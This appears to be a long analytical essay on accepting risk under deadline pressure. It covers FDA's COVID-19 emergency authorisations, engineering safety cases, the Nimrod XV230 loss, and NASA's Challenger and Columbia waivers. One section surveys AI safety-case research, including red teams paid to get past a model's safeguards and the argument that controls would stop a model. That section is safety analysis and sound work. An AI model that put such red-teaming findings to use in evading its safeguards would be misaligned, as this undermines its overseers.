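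The two-month rule would probably rule out a vaccine before the presidential election, CBS News reported in *FDA issues new vaccine guidance that pushes approval past election*. The rule was central to the White House's decision to hold up the guidance for weeks, according to BioCentury (2020), a biotechnology news service. *FDA issues COVID-19 vaccine EUA guidance after clash with White House* (Mezher, 2020) describes how FDA avoided further delay by including five pages of its advice to companies in the briefing papers for an advisers' meeting, then releasing the full guidance hours later. The rule was somewhat flexible, since Peter Marks, FDA's head of vaccines, said that a median of seven weeks would be acceptable.

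Pfizer applied on 20 November with data from a trial of about 44,000 people. FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization (EUA) for an Unapproved Product Review Memorandum* (2020) reports that 8 vaccinated people and 162 on placebo caught COVID-19, among 36,621 participants in the main analysis, split about evenly. Efficacy is the share of expected cases that the vaccine prevented, here 1 − 8/162, or about 95 per cent. The confidence interval ran from 90.3 to 97.6 per cent, far above the floor. On 10 December, the advisers voted 17 to 4 in favour, with one abstention.

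FDA issued the EUA the next day. RAPS, a professional body for regulatory staff, reports in *FDA authorizes Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine* that pressure had grown after Britain, Canada, Bahrain and Saudi Arabia acted first. Newspapers reported that the White House chief of staff had told Hahn to authorise the vaccine that day or resign, which Hahn disputed. By then the data had met a public standard, so pressure could speed up the paperwork but had little effect on whether the vaccine passed. However, the guidance was not legally binding, and a more compliant agency could have ignored it and still met the statute.

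The memorandum is also a good example of how to record uncertainty. It names the official with authority to sign, Marion Gruber, who had defended the follow-up rule in an October article with her colleague Philip Krause. It separately lists known benefits, unknown benefits, known risks and unknown risks. FDA did not know, for example, whether protection would last beyond two months, whether the vaccine would stop people passing on the virus, or whether it was safe in pregnancy.

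It also warned that wider use might reveal rare side effects. About 19,000 vaccinated people had been followed for a median of two months. By the rule of thumb used for the missile switches, a side effect that none of them had could still affect up to 1 person in 6,000. In June 2021 FDA added a warning about heart inflammation, a rare reaction that mostly affects young men.

### Who pays for an injury?

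Someone injured by an EUA product usually cannot sue. The Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness (PREP) Act of 2005 lets the health secretary protect manufacturers, distributors and health workers from claims for damages. The Congressional Research Service's *The PREP Act and COVID-19, Part 2* (2025) explains that the only exception is death or serious injury caused by "willful misconduct", so the protection covers ordinary negligence. The argument for it is that companies might otherwise refuse to make a product the country urgently needs.

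Injured people can instead apply to the Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program within one year of using the product. The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), another part of the health department, runs the programme. KFF's *Federal Vaccine Injury Compensation Programs* (2026), an overview from a health policy organisation, notes that department staff decide claims without a judge or hearing, that the programme pays no legal fees, and that claimants cannot appeal to a court.

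HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026) counts 14,152 COVID-19 claims up to 1 June 2026. Staff had decided 7,407 of them, found 109 eligible and paid 60. By comparison, KFF reports that the programme for routine vaccines, where special masters act much like judges, has found 48 per cent of decided claims eligible.

The low figure doesn't prove that the programme is unfair. Americans received more than 670 million doses of COVID-19 vaccine, and many people must have fallen ill soon afterwards by coincidence. The routine programme also has a table of injuries it presumes a vaccine caused, and there is no such table for COVID-19 products. But about three-quarters of the refusals were for missing medical records or a late application, so those claimants never learned whether the government thought the product had hurt them. Injured patients are not well protected,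 unlike the officials who accept the risk and the companies that sell the product.

### Does an EUA discourage proper trials?

Once people can get a product, they have less reason to join a trial in which they might receive a placebo. More than 70,000 Americans had received plasma through the Mayo programme by the time of the EUA, but it was still unclear whether plasma worked. Treatment under an EUA is not legally a clinical investigation, so it need not produce the kind of evidence a trial would.

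Advisers discussed this problem at length at the meeting on Pfizer's vaccine. The company expected to lose about 20 per cent of its placebo-controlled follow-up. To limit the damage, Dean Follmann, a government statistician, had proposed giving the vaccine to the placebo group and a placebo to the vaccinated group, without telling anyone which came first. Everybody would end up vaccinated, and researchers could still compare early with late vaccination to see how long protection lasted. Pfizer said it had considered the design but that it would be difficult to organise. In the following months it offered the vaccine to the placebo group, and most took it.

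Some loss of blinded follow-up was probably unavoidable, because it would have been hard to ask volunteers to go without a 95 per cent effective vaccine during a pandemic. FDA had insisted that an EUA was not in itself a reason to stop blinded follow-up. Pfizer still had an incentive to gather more evidence, because full approval would let it sell the vaccine after the emergency. It received that approval in August 2021, eight months after the EUA, with about 12,000 vaccinated people followed for at least six months. The incentive exists only because there is a stricter approval to seek after the temporary one, which is not the case for AI models.

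### Permissions that outlast the emergency

Under the original law, a declaration expired after one year unless the health secretary renewed it. Congress removed the time limit in 2013. When an EUA has lasted more than a year, the secretary must now write to the company explaining what stands in the way of full approval and what each side will do about it. A defender could say that yearly renewals tend to become a formality and that a lapse might take a useful test off the shelves, but the change means that a declaration continues until someone decides to end it.

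The COVID-19 authorizations have lasted for years as a result. The federal public health emergency ended on 11 May 2023, but the EUA declarations are legally separate and stayed in force. FDA revoked the three remaining vaccine EUAs on 27 August 2025. FDA's *Revocation of Emergency Use of Three Biological Products; Availability* (2025) gives two reasons: approved vaccines existed for older and high-risk people, and widespread immunity had reduced severe illness. The revocation was not based on safety concerns. It left healthy people under 65 without an approved or authorised vaccine, although doctors could still prescribe one off-label.

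Politics can influence the decision to end an EUA as well as the decision to issue one. RAPS's *FDA approves updated COVID vaccines with restrictions* quotes the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who presented the revocations as promises kept and complained that officials had used the EUAs "to justify broad mandates". The FDA relied on the statute's most open-ended ground, that "other circumstances" made revocation appropriate to protect public health.

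On 29 June 2026 Kennedy decided to end the remaining declarations. The EUAs for devices, such as tests, will end on 26 December 2026 and those for drugs and biological products on 29 June 2027, according to Big Molecule Watch's *HHS Sets Timeline to End COVID-19 Emergency Use Authorizations* (2026). The declaration for drugs will by then have lasted more than seven years. The decision still affects the antiviral Paxlovid, for example, which FDA's *Coronavirus (COVID-19)* lists as approved for certain adults but available to adolescents only under an EUA. The PREP Act's protection for COVID-19 vaccines will last until the end of 2029.

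The department presented the terminations as proof that emergency powers are "temporary and targeted" (quoted in RAPS's *This Week at FDA*), but they did not bring back the one-year limit. Two months later Kennedy issued another declaration, HHS's *Emergency Use Authorization Declaration* (2026), which allows EUAs for drugs that treat pain in wounded troops, including those hurt by firearms and explosives. Congress had widened the military ground for emergency declarations in 2017 to cover such threats. Better pain relief on the battlefield is a good cause, and FDA still has to judge each drug. But the declaration has no end date, and soldiers will face these threats as long as there are wars, so it is hard to see what would end this emergency.

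## How does a safety case show what is not yet known?

FDA's memorandum on Pfizer's vaccine listed the unknown risks separately. Engineers have a more elaborate way to record such gaps, called a safety case. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. British law has required one for offshore oil and gas platforms since the inquiry into the Piper Alpha fire, which killed 167 people in 1988, and the British armed forces write them for their aircraft. A reader should be able to trace any claim in the argument to a test result, or to the point where one is missing.

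### A small safety case

The hypothetical infusion pump company could write a safety case for its software update. The top claim rests on three sub-claims, all of which must hold. The table's last column shows what happens if the company stops the 100-hour bench test at 40 hours.

| Part of the case | Full test | Test stopped at 40 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim | The update is safe enough for adult wards | The update is safe enough for infusions of up to 12 hours on adult wards |
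| Context | Infusions last up to 72 hours | Pumps used for longer infusions keep the old software |
| Sub-claim 1: the low-battery alarm sounds on time | 200 alarm trials, no failures | Unchanged |
| Sub-claim 2: the software does not freeze during an infusion | 100 hours on the bench, no freeze | 40 hours on the bench, no freeze. Open item: hours 40 to 100, test manager, due Monday noon |
| Sub-claim 3: if the pump does freeze, a separate buzzer alerts a nurse | 30 forced freezes, buzzer sounded each time | Unchanged |
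| Assumptions | Bench pumps behave like ward pumps | The same, and nurses restart the pump before each infusion |

The company has weakened its top claim to fit the evidence. The limit of 12 hours preserves the original safety margin of 28 hours. It also adds the assumption that pumps are restarted often enough, because a pump that runs for a week without a restart could pass 40 hours during a short infusion. The drawback is that patients on longer infusions still get the late alarm.

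The company could instead leave the top claim unchanged and mark the second sub-claim as unsupported beyond 40 hours. Somebody with authority would then have to accept that risk, as the head of patient safety did earlier.

The gap disappears if someone rewords the second entry as "bench testing found no freezes", which is true after 40 hours and after 100. It also disappears if the company writes the case only after the test has stopped, because there would be no record that anyone had wanted 100 hours. The company should therefore write down the claims and the evidence they need before the results come in. Even then, the table has no row for a danger nobody thought of, such as an update that drains the battery faster.

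### How far must a risk come down?

British law also requires employers to keep reducing a risk after it has become fairly small. The Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 uses the phrase "so far as is reasonably practicable". The armed forces prefer "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP, which means essentially the same thing. An employer must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. This test goes back to a 1949 Court of Appeal case about a collapsed mine roadway.

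Suppose fitting a backup chip to all the company's pumps would cost £300,000 and prevent an expected 0.1 deaths over the pumps' lifetime. British government appraisals value a prevented death at roughly £2 million, so the benefit is about £200,000. An ordinary cost-benefit test would reject the chip, but under ALARP the company should probably fit it, because a cost of one and a half times the benefit is hardly gross disproportion.

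The Military Aviation Authority's *RA 1210*, a regulation on risk to life in British military flying, applies the same test. Under its ninth issue, replaced by a tenth in 2026, time and trouble count as well as money, and the disproportion must be larger where the risk is higher. Once a risk is ALARP, its owner must also decide whether the remaining risk is tolerable given the expected benefit. A risk that is tolerable for an urgent operation may not be for a less urgent one.

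Urgency therefore enters the calculation twice, as a reason against each precaution that causes delay and as a reason to tolerate the remaining risk. A tight enough deadline could make almost any precaution look disproportionate. *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, guidance from HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, offers some protection against this. It treats relaxing existing safeguards as exceptional, and its first example depends on new knowledge rather than a changed schedule, namely evidence that a substance is far less toxic than people thought.

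ALARP also works badly where knowledge is missing. The pump company knows that finishing the test would take 60 more hours, but it can't quantify how much risk that would remove, because it needs the test results to do so.

### The loss of Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006 Nimrod XV230, an RAF reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. The Ministry of Defence had finished a safety case for the Nimrod about eighteen months earlier.

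Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, investigated for the government and reported in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). According to the summary in Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'*, the most likely cause was fuel that overflowed from a tank during refuelling and ignited on a hot pipe. Design flaws introduced in 1969, 1979 and 1989 all contributed. The 1989 flaw came with the permanent equipment for in-flight refuelling, a capability engineers had first added to the Nimrod in a rush for the Falklands war of 1982.

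The manufacturer BAE Systems and the ministry's Nimrod project team wrote the safety case, and the defence research company QinetiQ was the independent adviser. It took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, and the review called it "a lamentable job from start to finish" (both quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*).

According to the executive summary reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE Systems left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified". These were open items like those in the pump table, and anyone who read the documents could have found them. But the review concluded that BAE Systems gave its customer the misleading impression that the work was complete, and that QinetiQ supported the sign-off without reading the reports. The project team then settled the outstanding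 hazards itself, on grounds the review found inadequate. These hazards included fire from the hot pipe, which the team rated as tolerable.

Some of the errors were easy to check. The safety case rated a fuel leak as improbable, but the RAF's board of inquiry later counted about 40 a year on average across the fleet. The safety case also assumed the pipe was used only while the engines were starting, but it could stay hot for long periods in flight. Aircrew or mechanics could probably have corrected both errors. In a speech, Haddon-Cave (2017) listed a lack of input from operators among the faults of such documents.

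Haddon-Cave traced the failure to a belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway", because it had flown for over 30 years. If so, the safety case could only confirm what everybody already believed, and it became a paperwork exercise. The ministry's logistics organisation was also trying to cut its output costs by 20 per cent in five years, and *The Nimrod Review* found that financial targets had displaced airworthiness as a priority. An internal team had warned in 1998 about low staffing and declining experience.

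*Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), a statement issued in December 2009, reports that the government accepted 80 of the 84 recommendations. The government created a new regulator, now the Military Aviation Authority, and a system of named "duty holders". Haddon-Cave also wanted safety cases to be short, home-grown and easy to understand, and to be renamed "risk cases", but the armed forces kept the old name.

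### Officers who answer for risk to life

A duty holder is a named officer who answers personally for risk to life. The Military Aviation Authority's *RA 1020* sets three levels of duty holder. The head of each service is its senior duty holder and appoints the others. An operating duty holder, a two-star officer, owns the safety case for each type of aircraft. Delivery duty holders are usually station commanders. The regulator must endorse appointments at the two lower levels, based on evidence of the officer's experience.

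Under RA 1210, delivery duty holders own Low risks, operating duty holders own Medium and High ones, and the senior duty holder owns Very High ones. The scale resembles the American one in MIL-STD-882E, but a British duty holder commands the people who fly the aircraft, while an American program manager runs the project that buys it. RA 1210 also states that a risk's place on the matrix doesn't determine whether it is ALARP or tolerable. An incoming duty holder must review every credible risk to life inherited from their predecessor.

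Duty holders must stop routine flying if they can't show that a risk is tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). The ordinary chain of command must not direct or try to influence them on safety. If budget planners overrule a duty holder's formal objection, a named person of at least two-star rank must take responsibility for that decision on the record, but the duty holder still doesn't have to accept the risk. This may be the most useful of the reforms, given how much savings targets contributed to the Nimrod's failings.

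It is harder to say how much the threat of legal liability adds. The ministry is part of the Crown, so prosecutors can't charge it under the 1974 Act, though they can charge individuals. RA 1210 states that only a court can decide definitively whether an ALARP argument was valid, and only after an accident or incident.

Other parts of defence have a looser version of the rule. The Ministry of Defence's *JSP 815 Element 4* (2026) requires commanders and managers to escalate any risk above the level they are authorised to accept, including reasonably foreseeable risks to life.

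### Flying on limited evidence

Most British military aircraft have a "release to service", a document that sets the limits within which crews may fly them. The Military Aviation Authority sets out the rules for it in *Regulatory Article (RA) 1300* (2014), now at Issue 9, dated 28 November 2025. Its consultation draft of that issue, *Release To Service and Equipment Not Basic to the Air System* (2025), provides for two kinds of exception. The Authority's *NAA 25/46* (2025), the notice that authorised the final text, lists the same changes as the draft.

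Both exceptions refer to the design safety target, a baseline the ministry sets for the design's safety when it buys the aircraft.

| | Clearance with limited evidence | Operational emergency clearance |
|---|---|---|
| When it applies | The full safety assessment is not available, but on the balance of evidence the aircraft stays within its target | The planned use is likely to raise the risk to life above the target |
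| Who signs | The release to service authority, who acts for the head of the service. For a whole aircraft, also the Secretary of State for Defence | The release to service authority. The operating duty holder must then enable it for a given activity |
| What the register must state | Which aircraft or units it covers, how it will be withdrawn, and the next review date | The same. The release must also indicate why the risk is high, and the duty holder must name the operation or the need |
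| When it ends | Review at least every 12 months, and a maximum life of five years | At the end of the period the duty holder defines, with a review at least every 12 months |

For the pump, a limited-evidence clearance would suit a 40-hour test that engineers have good reason to think the software would have passed. An emergency clearance would suit an update that hospitals badly need even though engineers know it freezes more often.

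The distinction usefully separates missing evidence from known danger, which a single risk rating tends to blur. But someone has to judge "on the balance of available evidence" which kind of case it is. In the missile safety switch example, 2,000 missing tests raised the risk rating and sent the decision to a more senior official. Under the British rule, engineers who were fairly confident in the switch could treat the same gap as limited evidence and avoid the extra decision by the duty holder.

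The Military Aviation Authority's *NAA 15/34* (2015) introduced the five-year limit, requiring units either to turn such clearances into ordinary ones within that time or to apply to the regulator. This at least discourages units from leaving the evidence missing. The 2025 draft sets no maximum for emergency clearances, so one could continue through annual reviews for as long as the duty holder can point to a need. The draft does limit them to hostile action, other life-threatening emergencies, training for these, and trials or planning for contingencies.

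A commander on operations can also order a flight outside the aircraft's approved limits. Under RA 1020, the commander then takes over the risk from the duty holder. If there is time to plan, the commander must seek the duty holder's advice first and record the reasons for going ahead. Otherwise, the commander can justify the decision afterwards. Except in the most unusual circumstances, the duty holder should approve wider limits within 72 hours or the flying should stop.

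### Does arguing for safety make people blind to danger?

In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued that asking engineers to show that a system is safe invites confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and believe evidence for what one already thinks. They will collect the tests that went well and interpret ambiguous results as favorable. Leveson would have them try to show that the system is unsafe, as a good hazard analysis does. Leveson also complained that most writing on safety cases explains how to prepare one but offers little evidence that they work.

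The Nimrod safety case fits this criticism almost perfectly, and Haddon-Cave's preference for "risk cases" also supports it. Defenders of safety cases have mostly accepted the danger and tried to build some opposition into the method.

One remedy is to have an independent reviewer challenge the safety case. The Nimrod's safety case had an independent adviser, so independence is not enough. A reviewer also needs time to read the documents, people who know the system, and the power to refuse to sign.

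Another way is to write the objections into the argument. In Assurance 2.0, a method by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, a "defeater" is a reason why a claim might be false. A defeater for the pump's second sub-claim might be that ward pumps run hotter than bench pumps and that heat causes the freeze. The team must refute it with evidence, change the design or the claim, or leave it in the case as a doubt that somebody has to accept. This gives a missing test an obvious place in the document. But the team may still list only the defeaters it can resolve, and the Nimrod team showed that people can close an open item without learning anything new about it.

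Authors can also state how confident they are in each claim. Suppose the pump team is 95 per cent sure of each of its three sub-claims. The chance that at least one is false is then at most 15 per cent, whether or not the doubts are related, so the team can be at least 85 per cent sure that all three are true. If the shortened test reduces confidence in the second sub-claim to 70 per cent, that minimum drops to 60 per cent. A manager who sees that figure will find it harder to treat the missing test hours as unimportant.

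The inputs to these calculations are often guesses, even though the arithmetic is sound. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway, two NASA researchers, reviewed proposed methods for calculating confidence in 2017 and found that they could produce implausible results. They advised against using such methods to decide whether to put a critical system into service until somebody had validated them. I would still keep the numbers, treating a figure such as 85 per cent as a rough estimate rather than a measurement, because even a rough estimate can show which sub-claim is weakest.

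### How the method reached AI

Two 2024 papers proposed using safety cases for the most capable AI models. In March, Clymer and colleagues' *Safety Cases* sorted the possible arguments into four types: the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, outside controls would stop it, it is trustworthy even though it could do harm, or credible AI advisers vouch for it. The paper also suggested that regulators read "risk cases" alongside safety cases, which would mean that a separate author presents Leveson's opposing view. In October, *Safety cases for frontier AI*, by Buhl and colleagues, described how companies could use safety cases in their own decisions and how governments might later require them.

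Inability arguments are the easiest to compare with the pump. A developer lists the ways a model might help someone carry out a cyberattack, chooses test tasks to stand in for each, and shows that the model fails them. An obvious defeater is that the testers may not have elicited the model's full ability. If they planned four weeks of attempts and stopped after one, the developer should either list the other three weeks as an open item in the case or claim only that the model failed with one week of effort, because claiming that it "cannot" do the task would hide the gap.

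*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applied Assurance 2.0 to an argument of this kind. It includes a checklist of defeaters and a way to decide which to investigate first. The researchers found credible probabilities very hard to obtain, but thought that trying to obtain them improved the safety case. They also had a language model play a panel of experts who estimate the probabilities and revise them in rounds. This makes the estimates easier to reproduce, but agreement within the panel is weak evidence because the language model may share the blind spots of the system under review.

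The paper identified no standard guidelines for how AI developers should assess confidence. It recommended that "safety-case red-teamers" from outside the company help look for defeaters. That would answer part of Leveson's criticism, provided the outsiders see the unfavourable test results as well as the finished argument.

AI models also need a safety case that can change after release, since their capabilities and the strength of their safeguards can change. *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Cârlan and colleagues, December 2024) proposes a system that ties claims to measurable indicators, so that when an indicator crosses its limit, the developer knows which parts of the argument to revise.

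*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), by Clymer and a different group of colleagues, works through a hypothetical example in which a developer pays a red team to get past a model's safeguards and measures how much effort it takes. The developer uses the result to model how many would-be attackers the safeguards would deter, and repeats the exercise while the public is using the system. If a new trick cuts the effort from weeks to hours, the estimated risk rises and the developer has to respond.

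A trigger like this may be better for a risk acceptance than an expiry date alone, because the permission can end as soon as its basis fails. But a trigger only works for things that somebody measures. A fixed review date still helps with dangers that have no indicator, and the British rules for limited-evidence clearances would provide a review every 12 months.

Some AI safety cases consist largely of openly stated gaps. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl and colleagues, 2025) concerns a future AI research assistant trained partly through debate, in which AI systems argue against each other before a judge. The argument needs four claims: the system has become good at debate, being good at debate makes it mostly honest, it will stay honest in use, and the setting in which it is used can tolerate some errors. The paper sets out the research problems that remain to be solved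 before the argument becomes convincing. A decision-maker could not approve a release on this basis but could see what was missing.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments*, the 2026 paper on how developers argue for safety, however, finds significant limitations in AI researchers' versions of the safety case and urges them to learn more from older industries. The Nimrod suggests a lesson about the authority of reviewers more than the form of the argument. The documents recorded the aircraft's open hazards, and the people who signed them had the authority to send the work back. An outside reviewer of an AI model usually lacks that authority, because the developer can release the model regardless of what the reviewer finds.

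## Why did NASA's written waivers fail, and what replaced them?

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of the two solid rocket boosters. As with the Nimrod, the danger was already documented. NASA had classed the joint as a part whose failure could kill the crew, and a senior official had signed a waiver that let the shuttle fly with it. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986) reconstructed this history.

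### The waiver for the booster joint

Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint, the second as a backup for the first. NASA graded every shuttle component by what would happen if it failed. As the Rogers Commission explains, Criticality 1 meant that a failure could destroy the vehicle or kill someone. Criticality 1R meant the same for a part with a backup. NASA's "fail-safe" rule required the shuttle to survive any single failure. A part that didn't meet this rule went into Criticality 1 and needed a waiver.

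In November 1980 NASA rated the joint Criticality 1R, while acknowledging in the same entry that rising pressure bent the joint and widened the gap, and that nobody knew whether the second ring would then seal. After more tests, the Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, moved the joint to Criticality 1 in December 1982. The new entry listed the effect of a leak as loss of the mission, vehicle and crew. Michael Weeks, a senior official at headquarters, approved the waiver on 28 March 1983, a week before the next launch. Two shuttle managers told the commission that the waiver was meant to let that flight go ahead, but Weeks denied this.

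The waiver was fairly good on paper, with a hazard, a worst case, a technical justification and a senior signature. But the people who approved it didn't really believe it. Glynn Lunney, then the shuttle programme manager, testified that he had assumed the second ring would work except when manufacturing tolerances added up badly. Neither the entry nor the waiver mentions this assumption. Some documents at Marshall and at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, still listed the joint as 1R long afterwards. NASA had formally accepted the risk of flying without a backup, but its managers still counted on one. The shuttle flew 19 times on that basis before Challenger's last launch.

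### Six more waivers

In June 1985 engineers took apart a booster nozzle from an April flight. The first O-ring in its joint had never sealed, and gas had eroded the second. Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, imposed a "launch constraint", which blocks launches until somebody resolves the problem or shows why it won't recur on the next flight. He then waived it for six flights in a row.

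The same person therefore imposed the constraint and lifted it. NASA's rules required Marshall to report constraints to the managers of the whole shuttle programme, but those managers never heard about this one. The commission found no mention of the constraint or its waivers in any briefing for a flight readiness review, the series of meetings at which NASA certified a shuttle for launch.

Five days before the launch, staff closed the problem in the tracking system too. In December 1985 Marshall had wanted to clear problems that had been open for more than six months, and Thiokol asked it to close this one, although engineers were still working on a fix. When the commission asked why Thiokol had made the request, the company's Brian Russell replied, "Because I was asked to do it." Mulloy called the closure a mistake.

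### The night before the launch

On 27 January forecasters expected 26°F (−3°C) at launch time. The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F. Cold rubber is stiff, and Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, later compared sealing the joint with it to pushing a brick, instead of a sponge, into a crack. In a teleconference that evening, Thiokol's engineers recommended delaying the launch until the rings reached at least 53°F.

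The Rogers Commission took testimony from most of the people involved. George Hardy of Marshall was "appalled" by Thiokol's recommendation not to launch, but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch. Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes off the line and took about thirty. During the break Jerry Mason, the most senior of them, told Robert Lund, the vice president of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol then reversed its advice and confirmed the reversal in a signed fax.

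Lund explained that the burden of proof had switched. Thiokol normally had to show Marshall that the boosters were ready, but that night "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready". Nobody could prove that the joint would fail, so the lack of data counted in favour of launching.

The managers already had data that would have helped. They compared temperatures only for flights with damaged O-rings, and saw no pattern. When the commission added the undamaged flights, all four launched at 63°F or below had heat damage, compared with three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones is about 1 in 300. The evidence is a little weaker than that figure suggests, because the commission chose the cut-off after seeing the data, but it is still strong, and the analysis would have taken about an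 hour.

Mulloy spoke by telephone that night to Arnold Aldrich, the programme manager, about rough seas where ships were due to recover the boosters. He did not mention the O-rings. His reason was that no launch rule covered the temperature of the joint, so there was nothing to waive. Any system that relies on waivers has this weakness, because a danger that no rule covers doesn't require a waiver. Aldrich and the three other top launch officials all testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections.

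### Normalisation of deviance

The best-known explanation is a process that the sociologist Diane Vaughan called the normalisation of deviance. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* discusses her book, which came out on the tenth anniversary of the accident. In the process she describes, engineers find damage that the design should not allow, analyse it, decide that it is tolerable and fly again. When the shuttle comes back safely, that damage comes to seem normal, and they judge the next, slightly worse case against the wider range. This can happen without anyone breaking a rule or feeling that they are gambling.

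| Flight | What engineers found | Why flights continued |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Gas had eroded a first O-ring by 0.053 inches | Nobody raised it at the next flight's readiness review |
| February 1984 | Erosion in two joints | Predicted maximum of 0.090 inches, and a ring with 0.095 inches missing had sealed in the laboratory |
| January 1985, at 53°F | Hot gas had passed the first ring in two main joints | "Limited exposure and redundancy" |
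| April 1985 | A first ring in a nozzle joint had lost 0.171 inches and never sealed | A stronger leak test on later flights |

The record fits this account well. The margin in 1984 was only about 5 per cent, and a year later a nozzle joint far exceeded the predicted maximum. In 1985 managers relied on redundancy that NASA had officially ruled out more than two years earlier. Richard Feynman, the physicist on the commission, compared the reasoning to Russian roulette, since each survival seemed to show that the risk was lower. But 24 flights without a loss are weak evidence of low risk, because by the rule of thumb used earlier for the missile switches, they are compatible with a risk of up to 1 in 8 per flight.

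But not everyone came to see the damage as normal. Marshall engineers called the design unacceptable in the late 1970s. In July 1985 Boisjoly warned Thiokol's management in writing that a failed joint could kill people, and a colleague, Robert Ebeling, began an October report with "HELP!" The night before the launch, the engineers wanted to stay within past experience, but the managers went outside it. Vaughan's idea therefore better explains why NASA was still using the joint than why it launched in freezing weather. The commission's finding that Thiokol changed its position "to accommodate a major customer" seems to be a better explanation for the launch.

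### Foam as an accepted risk

Seventeen years later, NASA lost a second shuttle in a similar way. Foam insulation broke off Columbia's external fuel tank during launch on 16 January 2003 and damaged a wing. The shuttle disintegrated on re-entry on 1 February, killing its crew of seven.

The original design rules did not allow the tank to shed foam that could endanger the shuttle. But the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) found that debris had hit the shuttle on every flight. For years NASA logged each known loss from the "bipod ramp", a thick wedge of foam near the front of the tank, as an anomaly to resolve before the next launch, but the resolutions became weaker. After a large piece came off in 1992, one office closed the matter as an "accepted flight risk" and another as not a safety issue. NASA's own definition of an accepted risk required the threat to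 be understood and unlikely to recur, and the foam loss met neither condition.

In October 2002 another piece of foam came off and struck a booster. This time managers declined to log it as an anomaly. They asked the tank office to find the cause by a date after the next launch, then postponed that deadline until after Columbia's planned return. At the readiness review that month, the safety office put the chance of avoiding a similar foam loss at 99 per cent. The board later counted foam losses on seven of the 72 flights with usable pictures, or about 10 per cent.

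The schedule probably influenced this. NASA had promised to launch Node 2, a section of the International Space Station, on 19 February 2004, and risked losing political support for the station if it missed that date. Meeting it required ten shuttle launches in under 16 months. Headquarters sent managers a screensaver that counted down to the date. Senior officials told the board there was no undue pressure, but many staff said there was, and the board believed the staff. Columbia wasn't going to the station, but delaying flights to investigate the foam would have put the date at risk.

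The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that NASA had never fixed the institutional causes of the Challenger accident. NASA still had safety staff, but the board said they often accepted critical risks without any supporting analysis.

### Who can say no

The board's chairman, Hal Gehman, blamed NASA's loss of internal "checks and balances", Warwick reported for FlightGlobal. The board recommended an engineering authority, independent of the shuttle programme, that would own the technical requirements and decide on all waivers to them. NASA developed this into its present system of technical authorities for engineering, safety and health. These officials report and get their funding through a separate chain from the managers who have to meet the schedule, so Mulloy could not have waived his own constraint under this system.

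NASA also wrote down a procedure for disagreement. Someone who objects to a decision can support it anyway or raise a formal dissent. For a dissent, the two sides jointly write up the facts they agree on, their positions and their reasons, and take the document to the next level of management. The dispute can go all the way up to NASA's administrator. If Thiokol's engineers had had this right and felt able to use it, their objection would have reached Aldrich in writing.

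Third, the people in danger, such as a crew, must now formally consent to the risk, either themselves or through a representative. Before Challenger, astronauts could not have given meaningful consent because they did not know about the joint. John Young, the head of the astronaut office, called it "the secret seal, which no one that we know knew about".

### The dissent over STS-121

The reforms had their hardest early test in June 2006. The first flight after Columbia had again lost a large piece of foam, so NASA removed that part of the insulation. The ice-frost ramps, lumps of foam over the brackets that hold pipes to the tank, were still a problem. Spaceflight Now reported that a large chunk of a new ramp design blew off in the wind tunnel, while the old design shed only a little foam. So the next mission, STS-121, would fly with the old ramps.

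NASA rated a catastrophe from the ramps as "probable" over the remaining life of the shuttle programme. According to Spaceflight Now, no shuttle had ever flown with a system formally in the "unacceptable risk" category. Wayne Hale, the programme manager, thought the risk was too great for someone at his level to accept, so the decision went to Michael Griffin, the administrator.

At the end of a two-day readiness review, Chris Scolese, the chief engineer, and Bryan O'Connor, the safety chief, crossed out the printed words of agreement on the flight certificate and wrote their own. *Opposition to flight hinges on risk to shuttle, not crew* (Harwood, 2006) reports that O'Connor's note began, "I am no go based on loss of vehicle risk", that Scolese's was similar, and that both men added that they would not appeal. *Dissent against STS-121 launch was widespread* (NASASpaceflight, 2006) describes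 a group of propulsion engineers who also considered the risk unacceptable.

Griffin overruled them and explained why at a press conference the same day (NASA, *STS-121 Post Flight Readiness Review Briefing*, 2006). Foam threatened the shuttle on re-entry rather than on the way up, so a damaged shuttle would still reach orbit, where the crew could inspect it, attempt a repair or wait on the space station. NASA was preparing a second shuttle, Atlantis, for a rescue, and Russian Soyuz capsules were a last resort. Griffin admitted that without these options he would have had to "think harder" about sending a crew. He limited the decision to a few flights, until a better ramp was ready. Waiting would squeeze the remaining station flights into the last years before the shuttle's retirement in 2010, creating more schedule pressure later. He also said that he would not want to continue the shuttle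 programme after another major accident.

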